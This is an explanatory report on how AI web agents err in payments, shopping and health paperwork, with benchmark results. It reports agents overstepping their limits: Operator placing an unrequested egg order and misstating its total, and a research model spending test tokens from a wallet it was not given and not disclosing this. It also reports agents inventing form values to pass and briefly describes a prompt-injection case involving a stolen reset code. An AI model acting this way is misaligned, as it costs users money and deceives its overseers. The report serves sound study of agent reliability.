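# Errors by AI web agents in health and financial transactions, and how users notice and correct them

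## How a web agent carries out a transaction and what is at stake

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a person by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer, including desktop programs. Both run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. While a chatbot's mistake gives the user incorrect text, a web agent's mistake can result in a wrong payment, a duplicate order or an appointment on the wrong day, which somebody then has to notice and correct.

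People use web agents to shop, make bookings, pay bills and fill in forms, and some have started using them for medical and insurance paperwork. How much of the damage from an error users can repair depends on details of the transaction, such as what the agent can see of a page, whose login it uses, and which click completes the transaction.

### The working loop

The clearest company description is OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that OpenAI has since discontinued. That agent worked from screenshots of its own browser window. The model used each picture to click a button, fill in a form or move to another page, and later screenshots let it adjust when a step went wrong. In outline, the cycle runs like this:

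1. The software captures the current page and passes it to the model, along with the user's request and the steps so far.
2. The model picks a next action, such as a click on a certain button or some text for a certain field.
3. The software performs that action in the browser.
4. The software captures the page again, changed or unchanged, and the cycle repeats.

It stops when the model judges the task finished, or when it needs something only the user has.

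The model can also receive a page as text, meaning the words, links and form fields in the page's code. The discontinued ChatGPT agent had both a visual and a text-based browser, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*. Most of an agent's actions imitate a person's, such as the simulated keyboard and mouse input described in Jacobs's *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*. Some websites now also offer functions that the agent can call without clicking anything. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that some of these functions may not appear on the page, so a user who watches the page may not see everything the agent could do there.

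Nothing in the basic loop checks the result independently. The agent determines whether a click worked by reading the next page, so if that page is ambiguous, the agent can't reliably determine what it has just done.

### Logins, cards and the committing action

A user might ask a web agent to "pay my $1,200 credit-card balance from savings by Friday". This request has four fields: the payee (the card company), the amount ($1,200), the source account (savings) and the date (by Friday). The agent has to access the user's bank account, find the payment form, fill in those fields and submit the form.

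Vendors handle the login in several ways. The old ChatGPT agent paused to let the user take over the browser, and captured no screenshots while the user typed the password. Its successor shows a secure sign-in form whose contents go straight to a browser on a remote computer, where the model cannot see them, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The session then persists for later tasks until it expires. Google lets its Gemini agent sign in with the user's stored passwords, with permission, according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, a November 2026 post. On a desktop, the agent may not need to log in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of a form on a site where the user is already signed in. These methods protect the password but do much less to limit what the agent can do once signed in, because it can generally use the same buttons as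 the account holder.

OpenAI and Google both use tokens that stand in for the real card number at checkout, which keeps the number from leaking. Google also lets the user set a hard spending cap, which limits how much one mistake can cost. Neither measure checks whether the agent is buying the right thing.

The most important step is the committing action, the click or request that makes a transaction take effect, such as "Pay", "Submit" or "Enrol". Before it, the agent has only produced a draft, and a wrong amount can be corrected without consequence. After a payment is committed, the bank has an instruction to carry out. The committing action can be hard to identify, since a shop with a saved card may commit the buyer on a single click, while an insurance form may have five "Continue" buttons before the one that commits the user.

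Approving a transaction, committing it and having it succeed are separate events. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI cautions in its release notes of 13 November 2026, *Mga note ng pag-release*, that approval alone does not confirm an order, and tells users to check the merchant's own confirmation. The merchant's fraud filters may still block the purchase (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). A user who approved a payment on Thursday and did not check for confirmation could miss Friday's deadline without knowing it.

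By late 2026 several widely used products can spend a user's money. OpenAI's cloud browser, available on paid ChatGPT plans other than Go, can work in signed-in accounts and asks for confirmation before a booking or payment, though OpenAI does not promise that it can finish every transaction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) limits the wallet at first to Pro subscribers in the United States, who use it through personal agents called dots. Google made Gemini's task mode free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India on 17 November, according to Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026). Gemini can buy goods after the user confirms or pre-approves the purchase. A separate Google feature, agentic checkout, buys a product with the user's selected Google Pay method, according to Google's help page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions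 guide* bars its browser agent from purchases, financial transactions and trades, whatever permissions the user grants, so that agent could not make the $1,200 payment. On health, Google's post mentions sorting medical bills and keeping track of insurance renewals, which are much more limited tasks than paying a claim or choosing a plan. Meta's Muse agent also shops for its more than 10 million users, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, although Amazon has blocked it and delivery companies see relatively few orders from agents so far.

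### What counts as an error

An error here is an outcome the user did not ask for, regardless of how smoothly the agent reached it. Opening the wrong menu and backing out is therefore not an error, but paying the wrong card is a serious one, even if the agent completed every step without difficulty. Doing nothing can also be an error. If the agent hasn't paid the card company by Friday, the user may owe a late fee.

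In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 221 Reddit posts and 14 user interviews to study "unintended consequences", which they define as unanticipated, negative outcomes. Their examples include wrong items, wrong quantities and misdirected messages. This definition is slightly narrower because it leaves out deviations that happen to do no harm. Counting those as errors seems better for estimating an agent's reliability, since paying from checking when the user said savings is harmless only if checking has enough money that day.

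An attack differs from an agent's own mistake because a third party sets out to cause the bad outcome. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and reads a malicious comment, which tells it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile site. By contrast, AARP recounts a February 2025 incident in which OpenAI's Operator, an earlier web agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, which no outsider intended. The user may see an unfamiliar charge in either case, but an attacker can study the safeguards and work around them. Evidence that people catch one kind of problem therefore applies only partly to the other.

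### Grading the stakes

Errors differ in how much harm they do, how fully they can be undone, and how late they are noticed. The harm can differ from the amount entered on the form. If an agent tries to pay $1,200 from an account that holds $900, the user may be charged a fee and miss the payment without the $1,200 ever being transferred.

Reversibility means how far, at what cost and until when someone can undo the effect of an action. Because the chance to undo an error can expire, reversibility depends partly on how late the user notices it. A user who receives the wrong shoes will notice on delivery, usually within the return period. A user whose payment went to the wrong credit card may notice only when the other card's issuer complains, and one with a badly chosen insurance plan may not notice until the first rejected claim, when enrolment has already closed.

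*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, from reading data to handing powers to other agents, and grades how reversible each class is. The table lists these classes and grades. The consumer examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Class | Reversibility | A consumer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
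| A1 Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Look up the card balance |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Not applicable | Work out whether savings covers $1,200 |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully reversible | Prepare a payment for the user to send |
| A4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible | Suggest paying from checking instead |
| A5 Write internal records | Reversible | Save the card company as a payee |
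| A6 Submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible | Close a support case |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Write to the card company about a charge |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Partially reversible | Schedule the $1,200 for Friday, with time to cancel |
| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Send the $1,200 now |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | Submit a tax return |
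| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | Change who can sign in to the account |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifying | Pass the task and the login to another agent |

The date field determines whether the card payment falls in A8 or A9. If the agent schedules the payment for Friday, the user has a few days to notice a wrong payee and cancel. Sending it immediately removes that chance, but also the risk that a scheduled payment fails on the last day. The instruction "by Friday" permits either, so an agent that picks one without telling the user decides how reversible the payment will be.

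Hsu and colleagues circulated the scheme as a working draft in September 2026 and wrote it for agents that financial institutions run themselves. "Irreversible" is probably too strong for some consumer payments, since a merchant may agree to a refund or a card company may return an overpayment. The ordering is still useful because it separates how dangerous an action is from how independently the agent acts. On the action scale alone, they rank a fully autonomous agent that only reads as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier, which clearly applies to medical records.

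Their scheme also requires an institution to list which classes each agent may and may not use, and to enforce the list through the agent's own access rights. A consumer's agent, however, usually has all the access that the consumer's login gives. The vendor's rules, such as Anthropic's bans on creating accounts and on permanent deletions, are mostly what keeps it from using higher classes.

### Expected loss, and what an average leaves out

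The pieces fit into one formula:

Expected loss = chance of error × chance it is missed before taking effect × chance it is not reversed × size of loss

Each probability is conditional on the one before it, so the chance of a miss applies only to errors, and the chance of no reversal only to errors that someone missed. For the card payment, take some invented figures. The agent gets 2 percent of such payments wrong, the user misses 60 percent of the wrong ones, nobody manages to reverse half of those, and each then costs the full $1,200:

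0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,200 = $7.20 per transaction

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. A better model lowers the chance of error, a confirmation prompt that people read lowers the chance that they miss an error, a cancellation window makes reversal more likely, and a spending cap limits the size of the loss. If a bank refunds the user, the error counts as reversed for the user in this formula, although the loss may only have moved to the bank.

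Using simple averages in the formula can understate the expected loss, because errors that are hard to notice are often hard to reverse as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all errors are glaring and half are subtle. Users miss 20 percent of the glaring errors and fail to reverse 10 percent of those they miss. They miss all of the subtle errors and fail to reverse 90 percent. The simple averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, which give an expected loss of $7.20. But the share of errors that end in a loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.9, or 0.46, rather than the 0.30 found by multiplying the averages. The true expected loss is $11.04, almost all of it from the subtle errors.

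The $7.20 expected loss is an average. On the original figures, 994 payments in 1,000 result in no loss and six lose $1,200 each. A shop order with a 60 percent chance of wasting $12 has the same expected loss, but users would soon learn to avoid that nuisance, whereas $1,200 may be somebody's rent. A person who delegates 100 payments, each with a 0.6 percent risk of losing $1,200, has about a 45 percent chance of at least one unrecovered loss, if the errors are independent.

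Larger, rarer losses are even harder to detect. Suppose one transaction in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $50,000, say because a house deposit is sent to the wrong account. That adds $5 to the average loss per transaction, nearly as much as all the ordinary errors together. Yet a trial of 1,000 transactions would have about a 90 percent chance of including no such error, and its organisers would then report an average loss of around $7.

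## How errors enter a purchase, a form or an account change

The agent can make a mistake at any of five steps in the $1,200 card payment: interpreting the request, planning a route through the bank's website, reading each page, filling in the payment form and submitting the payment. Early mistakes tend to carry through to the end. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong credit card can fill in every later field correctly and still pay the wrong company.

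In their study of Reddit posts and interviews, Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures that users described into four stages.

| Stage | What goes wrong | A user's example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent misunderstands the request or cannot break it into steps | Told to open a spreadsheet program, an agent created a survey |
| Action | The agent clicks the wrong thing or cannot find the right one | An agent stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage |
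| Output | The agent returns false or unsuitable results | An agent made up LinkedIn details and email addresses |
| Feedback | The agent does not notice or correct its error, or responds too slowly | An agent kept entering and leaving a settings menu, looking for an item it never found |

This scheme has no separate stage for the action that commits the user to a transaction, so it groups an accidental order under faulty actions with misplaced clicks that only waste the user's time. The study is most useful as a source of concrete cases. It cannot give failure rates, because people seldom post about tasks that go smoothly, and most of the interviewees were students or worked in technology.

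### Interpreting the request

A request can look complete but leave details open. If a user with two credit cards writes "Pay my $1,200 credit-card balance from savings by Friday", the request doesn't specify which card to pay, and "by Friday" could mean that the money leaves savings by Friday or that it reaches the card company by then. The agent can ask, or it can make a silent assumption, which means settling an open detail without telling the user.

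Users often give agents incomplete instructions. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks for pairs of competing agents. Their instructions averaged about 17 words and often omitted necessary details. Agents that worked only through the screen typically guessed at the missing details, although Operator and Claude Sonnet 4 were better at asking the user. Participants in *Morae* (2025), a study of agents that pause for user choices, gave 107 underspecified commands, including a request for the "best chocolate" on a shop's website with no criteria for "best".

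*EgoUseBench* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of silent assumptions. It tests agents on websites while giving them images from the user's viewpoint. In 28 of its tasks, the agent may need to clarify which item the user means. Reviewers checked what the agent knew when it chose in the 78 runs where four models ended with the right item. In 69 of these runs, the request could still be read in at least two ways that called for different choices on the website. Only three agents had received a clarifying answer first. An ordinary success score counts all 78 runs as correct, so it does not show how often the agent was guessing. The review covered only successes, so it does not measure how many guesses went wrong.

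If a user had two cards and an agent picked one at random, it would use the right card half the time. After the first correct payment, the user might think the agent reliably picks the intended card.

Current models still meet far fewer of a task's requirements when people phrase requests in their own way. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 74 tasks, without changing the tasks themselves, as different simulated users would put them, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average share of requirements met fell from 68.9 percent to 44.1 percent. The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but only 24 percent of the 609 questions they asked were about something the user had left out.

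Asking better questions would recover only part of that loss. In about 60 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got it wrong. Another 11 percent were not really errors, because the user had told the agent to stop before a step the scoring required. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question did not recover the loss.

### Planning the steps

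Before submitting the card payment, an agent should check that savings holds $1,200. If it takes the same steps in the wrong order, it finds any shortfall only after the bank has the instruction. No study has measured this particular mistake, but shopping agents make a closely related one when they check a spending limit too late.

*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes an agent that had to find three candidates in each furniture category, then choose the combination with the highest total rating within a $1,000 budget. Instead it picked items one at a time until the total passed $1,000, and then stopped. Some categories stayed empty, although cheaper items would have let it fill them. This is a single comparison in a paper that argues for a different way of building agents, but it shows how an agent can understand a price cap and still exceed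 it by choosing item by item when the cap applies to the whole basket.

The difficulty persists in larger tests. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), where agents fill a basket within a budget and use coupons, the best of 22 configurations succeeded on 61.2 percent of 291 tasks. Two main obstacles were meeting requirements that build up across items and choosing between coupons that cannot be combined.

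*Computer Agent Arena* found that even strong models often lost track of intermediate goals in long or repetitive tasks. An agent told to make a payment from savings might therefore lose track of that instruction after a login, two security screens and a search for the payee, and accept the form's default account.

### Reading the page

Web agents can misread text that is plainly on the screen. In a Washington Post column that the NZ Herald republished, a journalist asked Operator to find a cheaper plan on an internet provider's website. Operator reported one for $13 a month, but it had missed a minus sign. The page showed −$13, meaning $13 less than the journalist's current price of $68. Operator gave the right total only after the journalist noticed that the number was implausible and asked for the full price with taxes and fees. It also found fine print that raised the price by $16 after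 an introductory period.

A page can also change after the agent takes a screenshot of it. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees described buttons that appeared for only a few seconds, which agents missed because each action took them around five seconds. Small buttons and checkboxes without a nearby label also caused trouble. On a bank's website, a slow agent might rely on a balance that another payment has reduced since the screenshot. This is an inference from how the agents work, since none of these studies measured payments that failed because of an outdated balance.

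### Filling in the fields

An agent can understand the request and the page and still enter the wrong value. One user in Zhang and colleagues' study asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and 27th. Other users watched an agent repeatedly select the wrong spreadsheet column, often one next to the correct column. In another case, the agent announced a click at (637, 20) but clicked at (1274, 40). Both coordinates were exactly doubled, which suggests that the agent and the computer were measuring the screen on different scales. In a payment form, an agent that misses by one row in a menu could select the wrong account or payee.

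Some agents failed to find the recipient of a message because the name on the profile differed from the name the user had given. The same mismatch can occur in a bank's list of payees, where the company a user calls "my Visa" may appear under the name of a processing firm.

*Computer Agent Arena* also recorded agents that added text to a field instead of replacing what was there. The consequences depend on the field. If an agent types 1200 after a minimum payment of 35 that is already in the amount box, the box reads 351200, and the bank will probably reject the payment. But if a shop's quantity box already holds a 1 and the agent types 2 after it, the shop will accept an order for 12 items instead of 2.

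Required fields add a further risk because an agent can't continue until it enters something in them. One interviewee described an agent that typed "example" into the address field when it didn't have the user's address. The same interviewee described an agent that ordered far too much when the request gave no quantity. An invented but plausible phone number or policy number would be much harder to spot than "example", although it is unclear from these reports how often agents enter one.

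### Committing, and committing twice

At the final step, the agent may submit the transaction too early, submit it without permission, fail to submit it, or submit it more than once. One user reported that an agent ordered two items without notifying anyone. Another reported that an agent got the order details right but then stalled at a payment screen it could not operate.

Repeated submission is the best measured of the errors at these five points. Suppose the agent clicks "Pay" and the page hangs until the connection times out. The bank may never have received the instruction, it may have made the payment but its reply got lost, or it may still be processing the payment. The agent can't tell which. Retrying is the right response on most web pages, and agents in *WAREX* (2025), a test on faulty websites, are expected to refresh and retry as a person would. But on a payment page, a retry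 can send a second $1,200 payment.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, including a billing service, over 25,930 episodes. The agents called the services' functions directly, without clicking through web pages, and Li injected faults such as timeouts. In some episodes the first request had gone through and the agent could look this up. Here the strongest models, with an instruction to do everything exactly once, produced a duplicate in only 0.5 percent of episodes, and weaker models in 18 percent. But when the first request was still on its way, the strongest models produced duplicates in 56 percent. In one version of this fault, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. Applied to the card payment, the sequence would be:

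1. At 10:00:00 the agent clicks "Pay" and the page times out.
2. At 10:00:30 the agent checks the list of recent payments and finds nothing.
3. At 10:00:40 the agent submits the payment again, and it goes through.
4. At 10:01:30 the original payment goes through as well, and $2,400 has left savings.

The agent in this example behaved carefully, and Li proves that more checking cannot fully solve the problem. An agent that always completes a payment within ten minutes, even if the first request fails, must resubmit a failed request within that time. If the first request is instead slow and takes effect after eleven minutes, the agent cannot distinguish it from a failed request during those ten minutes, so it resubmits and the user pays twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few services do.

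The reliable way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given label. When Li made such keys available for every action that changes something, duplicates fell from 28 percent of episodes to 4 percent. On an ordinary payment page, however, the website's owner has to build in this protection, because the agent can only press the button provided.

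Agents create far fewer duplicates when they check whether the first attempt went through before retrying. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that retried without checking produced duplicates in 32, 52 and 76 percent of runs as the faults became more severe. With a check before each retry, the rates fell to 0, 16 and 20 percent. The experiments caused faults on purpose, so these rates apply to transactions in which a fault has already occurred, presumably a small share of all payments.

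Charges can also repeat without the user clicking "Pay" again. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) describes leaving OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, to work on a project during a trip. The agent fell into a loop of reviewing the same data, and each time it used up its credit, the account bought another $5 worth. The bill came to just under $500. Albergotti had never set a limit on these automatic top-ups, so nothing stopped them.

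### The egg purchase

The same Washington Post column describes Operator's $31 egg purchase in full. The journalist told Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it an address. Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services to search them, so the journalist provided the logins without considering that the accounts also had saved credit cards.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. The journalist said Operator could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, and the journalist walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the journalist's phone showed an alert from the card company for a purchase on Instacart.

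| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Errors entered at several of the five points. The user asked for information, but Operator placed an order. The eggs it bought cost more than twice as much as the ones it had already found, although Mercato's $20 minimum complicates the comparison. Operator added a tip and a priority fee on its own. It then understated the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

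The permission to add eggs on Mercato may help explain what happened. Shopping sites often show the full delivered price only after someone fills a cart, enters an address and goes to the checkout page. By then, one more click by the agent would place the order. Someone who asks an agent what it would cost to pay off a card early could run the same risk if the bank shows the answer on a page with a "Pay" button.

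OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* states that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order, so Operator should have asked before that last click. OpenAI told the journalist that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally did not ask.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) class the purchase as a "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. They found boundary violations in 261 of 695 documented incidents. The category extends well beyond shopping and includes a case in which an image tool lightened a student's skin when asked for a more professional photo. The incidents come from public databases of reported cases, so the count doesn't measure how common these violations are among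 ordinary users.

A more recent case suggests that better models do not automatically remove this problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model was given a coding task that required a network fee, but no money or permission to spend any. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model searched 362 addresses, found a wallet it could open, paid with tokens from it and did not disclose this. The tokens had no value outside testing, and the model was still in training, so the case is weak evidence of how often shopping agents overspend. But as with the eggs, the agent had access to a means of payment and used it without permission.

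### Harm from harmless instructions

The egg request was harmless, and a person would probably have understood it. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for harmless instructions that lead agents to do damage. They looked for cases in which the agent deliberately works towards a harmful result because it has misunderstood what the user wants. They excluded plain slips, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". In one example, the user wanted to create an account with limited access to a computer, but the agent changed the settings for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

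The researchers varied only the wording of the instructions. From 66 ordinary desktop tasks, they created 361 starting points, each pairing a plausible harm with a slightly changed instruction. An agent carried out the instruction, and a language model judged the record of the agent's actions. If the agent caused no harm, another model reworded the instruction and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds. Further checks rejected any wording that was unrealistic or openly asked for the harm. The table gives the share of starting points that eventually led to harmful behaviour when GPT-5 did the rewording.

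| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers counted only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with the original wording, so the new wording very probably caused the harm. The Opus results are not directly comparable because the researchers tested it on a random sample of 120 starting points.

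These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the method kept changing the instruction until something went wrong. Between 69 and 86 percent of the successful cases needed more than the first wording. The automatic judge also somewhat overcounted harm, as human reviewers confirmed 79.5 percent of the flagged cases they examined. The study does show that a harmful wording often exists close to a safe one, and that it often affects more than one agent. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed wordings to seven other agents, three times each, between 35 and 54 percent of the wordings caused harm at least once.

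None of the tasks involved a payment, but the recurring patterns would still apply to an account change. In one of them, a vague request to clean something up led the agent to delete too much. A user who asks an agent to "remove my old cards" from a shopping account might lose the card that pays for a subscription.

### The same request, run again

An agent can also fail on a request it has already handled correctly. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. The agent solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once, but only about 36 percent all ten times. On roughly 42 percent of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

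Randomness may partly explain why an agent completes a task on one attempt and fails it on another, since a language model normally picks each word partly by chance. In tests, removing that chance helped two of three smaller models and made the third less reliable. Even the best of them then solved only about a fifth of the tasks three times in a row. Cosmetic changes to the computer's display also cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three, from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. A bank that redesigns its payment page could have a similar effect, even if every button still does the same thing.

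Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times. After each failure, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of tasks solved three times out of three.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries with an explanation |
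|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Both kinds of help used the test's scoring, so they relied on more information than most real users would have. A person paying a bill may not know which detail the agent has misunderstood, and retrying after a payment is riskier than retrying in a test environment.

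The remaining explanation is that an agent chooses different strategies on different runs, some of which are more fragile than others. To test this, the researchers gave each agent a plan based on its earlier attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5 rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67.3 to 66.2 percent. A plan that worked before can therefore help, but it does not guarantee success. Similarly, if an agent made a user's card payment correctly in October, that does not establish that it will make the November payment correctly.

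### The arithmetic of long tasks

A common argument holds that long tasks are risky because small errors add up. If a task has *n* steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that it gets all of them right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

Chance of success = *p*ⁿ

Suppose the card payment takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.5 percent of the time. The chance of a payment with no errors is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 percent. With 100 steps, that chance falls to about 61 percent. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they rest on two poor assumptions.

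Errors in different steps are often not independent, because several wrong steps can have the same cause. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments of 20 steps each and gets 0.5 percent of the steps wrong, or 10 steps in total. If each error falls in a different payment, 10 payments fail. But if the agent chooses the wrong card in two payments and consequently gets five steps wrong in each, only those two fail, so 98 percent of the payments succeed instead of 90 percent at the same error rate per step.

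Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole runs. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6 percent of single runs. If runs were independent, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 19 percent of tasks, but it did so on 45.4 percent. Multiplying the average gives a result that is far too low because some tasks are easy for the agent nearly every time and others are hard nearly every time. The formula can also be too optimistic. If the 99.5 percent was measured on short tasks, it may not hold at step 80, when the agent has begun to lose track of the request.

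The formula also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but an agent that opens the wrong menu can notice and go back. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises from 99.5 to 99.75 percent, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 90 to about 95 percent. Agents do not always recover, and users have watched them return to the same menu repeatedly. Some repairs also cause new problems, such as a second payment after a timeout.

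## How often agents fail and whether they say so

Formulas like these only estimate how often agents fail. Researchers measure the failure rate by giving an agent a whole task and checking the outcome. This is difficult with payments and orders because a mistake in a real shop can spend real money. Most tests therefore use imitation websites, which are safe and easy to reset but often lack the bot detection, login checks and changing layouts of real sites.

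### Testing agents on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real websites without placing real orders. A person first completed each task, and the researchers noted which request to the website would finalize it. When an agent later tried the task, it browsed, logged in and filled in forms on the live site, but software in the browser saved a copy of that request and blocked it before it reached the website. In the 153 runs by people, the software caught every such request and never blocked ordinary browsing.

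The benchmark has 153 tasks on 144 websites, such as ordering food, requesting insurance quotes and applying for jobs. The agents acted for an invented user with an email account and a fake credit card. The researchers left out tasks that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone, as well as payments they could not safely block. These exclusions remove some of the transactions in which an error would do the most harm.

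Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed or failed each run by comparing the agent's actions and the blocked request with the person's run. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 percent of the runs where it was also the agent and 85 percent of GPT-5.4's runs. Agents could take a different route from the person, but they failed if they got a key detail wrong or left it out. They could also pass without sending the final request, such as by completing every step before a phone check. Only 111 of the 1,224 runs triggered the block, while about 215 passed, so at least about 48 percent of the passing runs ended at another permitted point.

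| Model | All tasks | Finance | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 3 of 6 | 10 of 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 3 of 6 | Not given |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 2 of 6 | 3 of 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 2 of 6 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 1 of 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 16 |

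All eight models failed 68 of the tasks. There seem to be no published ClawBench scores for models released in the second half of 2026, so the table probably understates what current agents can do.

The researchers read 26 failed runs by Sonnet 4.6, the best model, to find out why it failed. Bot detection stopped eight of them, seven ended just before the final submission, and five got stuck at a login or sign-up page. The agent chose the wrong product in four, fell into a loop in three and invented a value for a field in two. Some runs are counted in more than one category. In one of the unfinished purchases, the agent put the two correct skincare products in the cart and went to the checkout, but the run ended while it was typing the street address.

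Stopping early was common among the other models too. Six of the eight often reached the final confirmation but did not complete it. Some of this may be caution that a real user would want. Agents in the test were told not to ask for confirmation, but products such as OpenAI's cloud browser ask before a payment, so an agent that fails the test by stopping at "Place order" might do well with a user present.

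Some runs marked as passes contain errors that would matter to a user. Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes for a user in Toronto from a website that serves only the United States. When the site rejected the Canadian postal code, the agent entered one for New York and passed, with quotes that a real user in Toronto could not have used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that passed after entering an invented phone number on a charity form.

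### Benchmarks for money, tax, health and checkout

Other benchmarks come closer to financial and medical transactions, though each covers only part of what a consumer's agent does. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested small payments for data. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) had agents do the work of bank staff at two simulated banks, and *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) had them do the work of a hospital's billing office. *Law And Order* (2026) covers calculating tax returns.

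| Area | Source | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Chen and colleagues | 80 | Correct answer, payments and expense report | 79 of 80 (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Banking, one instruction | Rupawalla | 25 | Every scored requirement met | 55.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Banking, with a simulated colleague | Rupawalla | 25 | Every scored requirement met | 44.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
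| Tax calculation | *Law And Order* | Apparently 51 returns | Every cell of the return correct | 100% (GPT-6) |
| Medical administration | Bedi and colleagues | 135 | Every subtask correct | 36.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Online shopping | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 16 | Correct order up to the blocked request or another permitted end point | 10 of 16 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The near-perfect payment score comes from a fairly forgiving setting. The agents paid simulated sellers in a digital currency, often a tenth of a cent at a time, and each model tried each task once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also operates the service it used to run the models. None of the three best models made a payment or budget error in 80 tasks, but an agent that gets 2 percent of payments wrong would still have about a 20 percent chance of making no errors in that many tasks.

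Calculation problems can disappear quickly, as the tax results show. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that models given all the necessary information still used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility. In *Law And Order*, models translate the tax rules into computer code that does the calculation. GPT-5.5, on a medium setting, got 91.1 percent of cells right this way but only 29.4 percent of whole returns, because a return is correct only if every cell is right. GPT-6 got every return right. These tests do not cover collecting a year's documents or typing the figures into a tax website, where an agent could still misread a page or enter a number in the wrong field.

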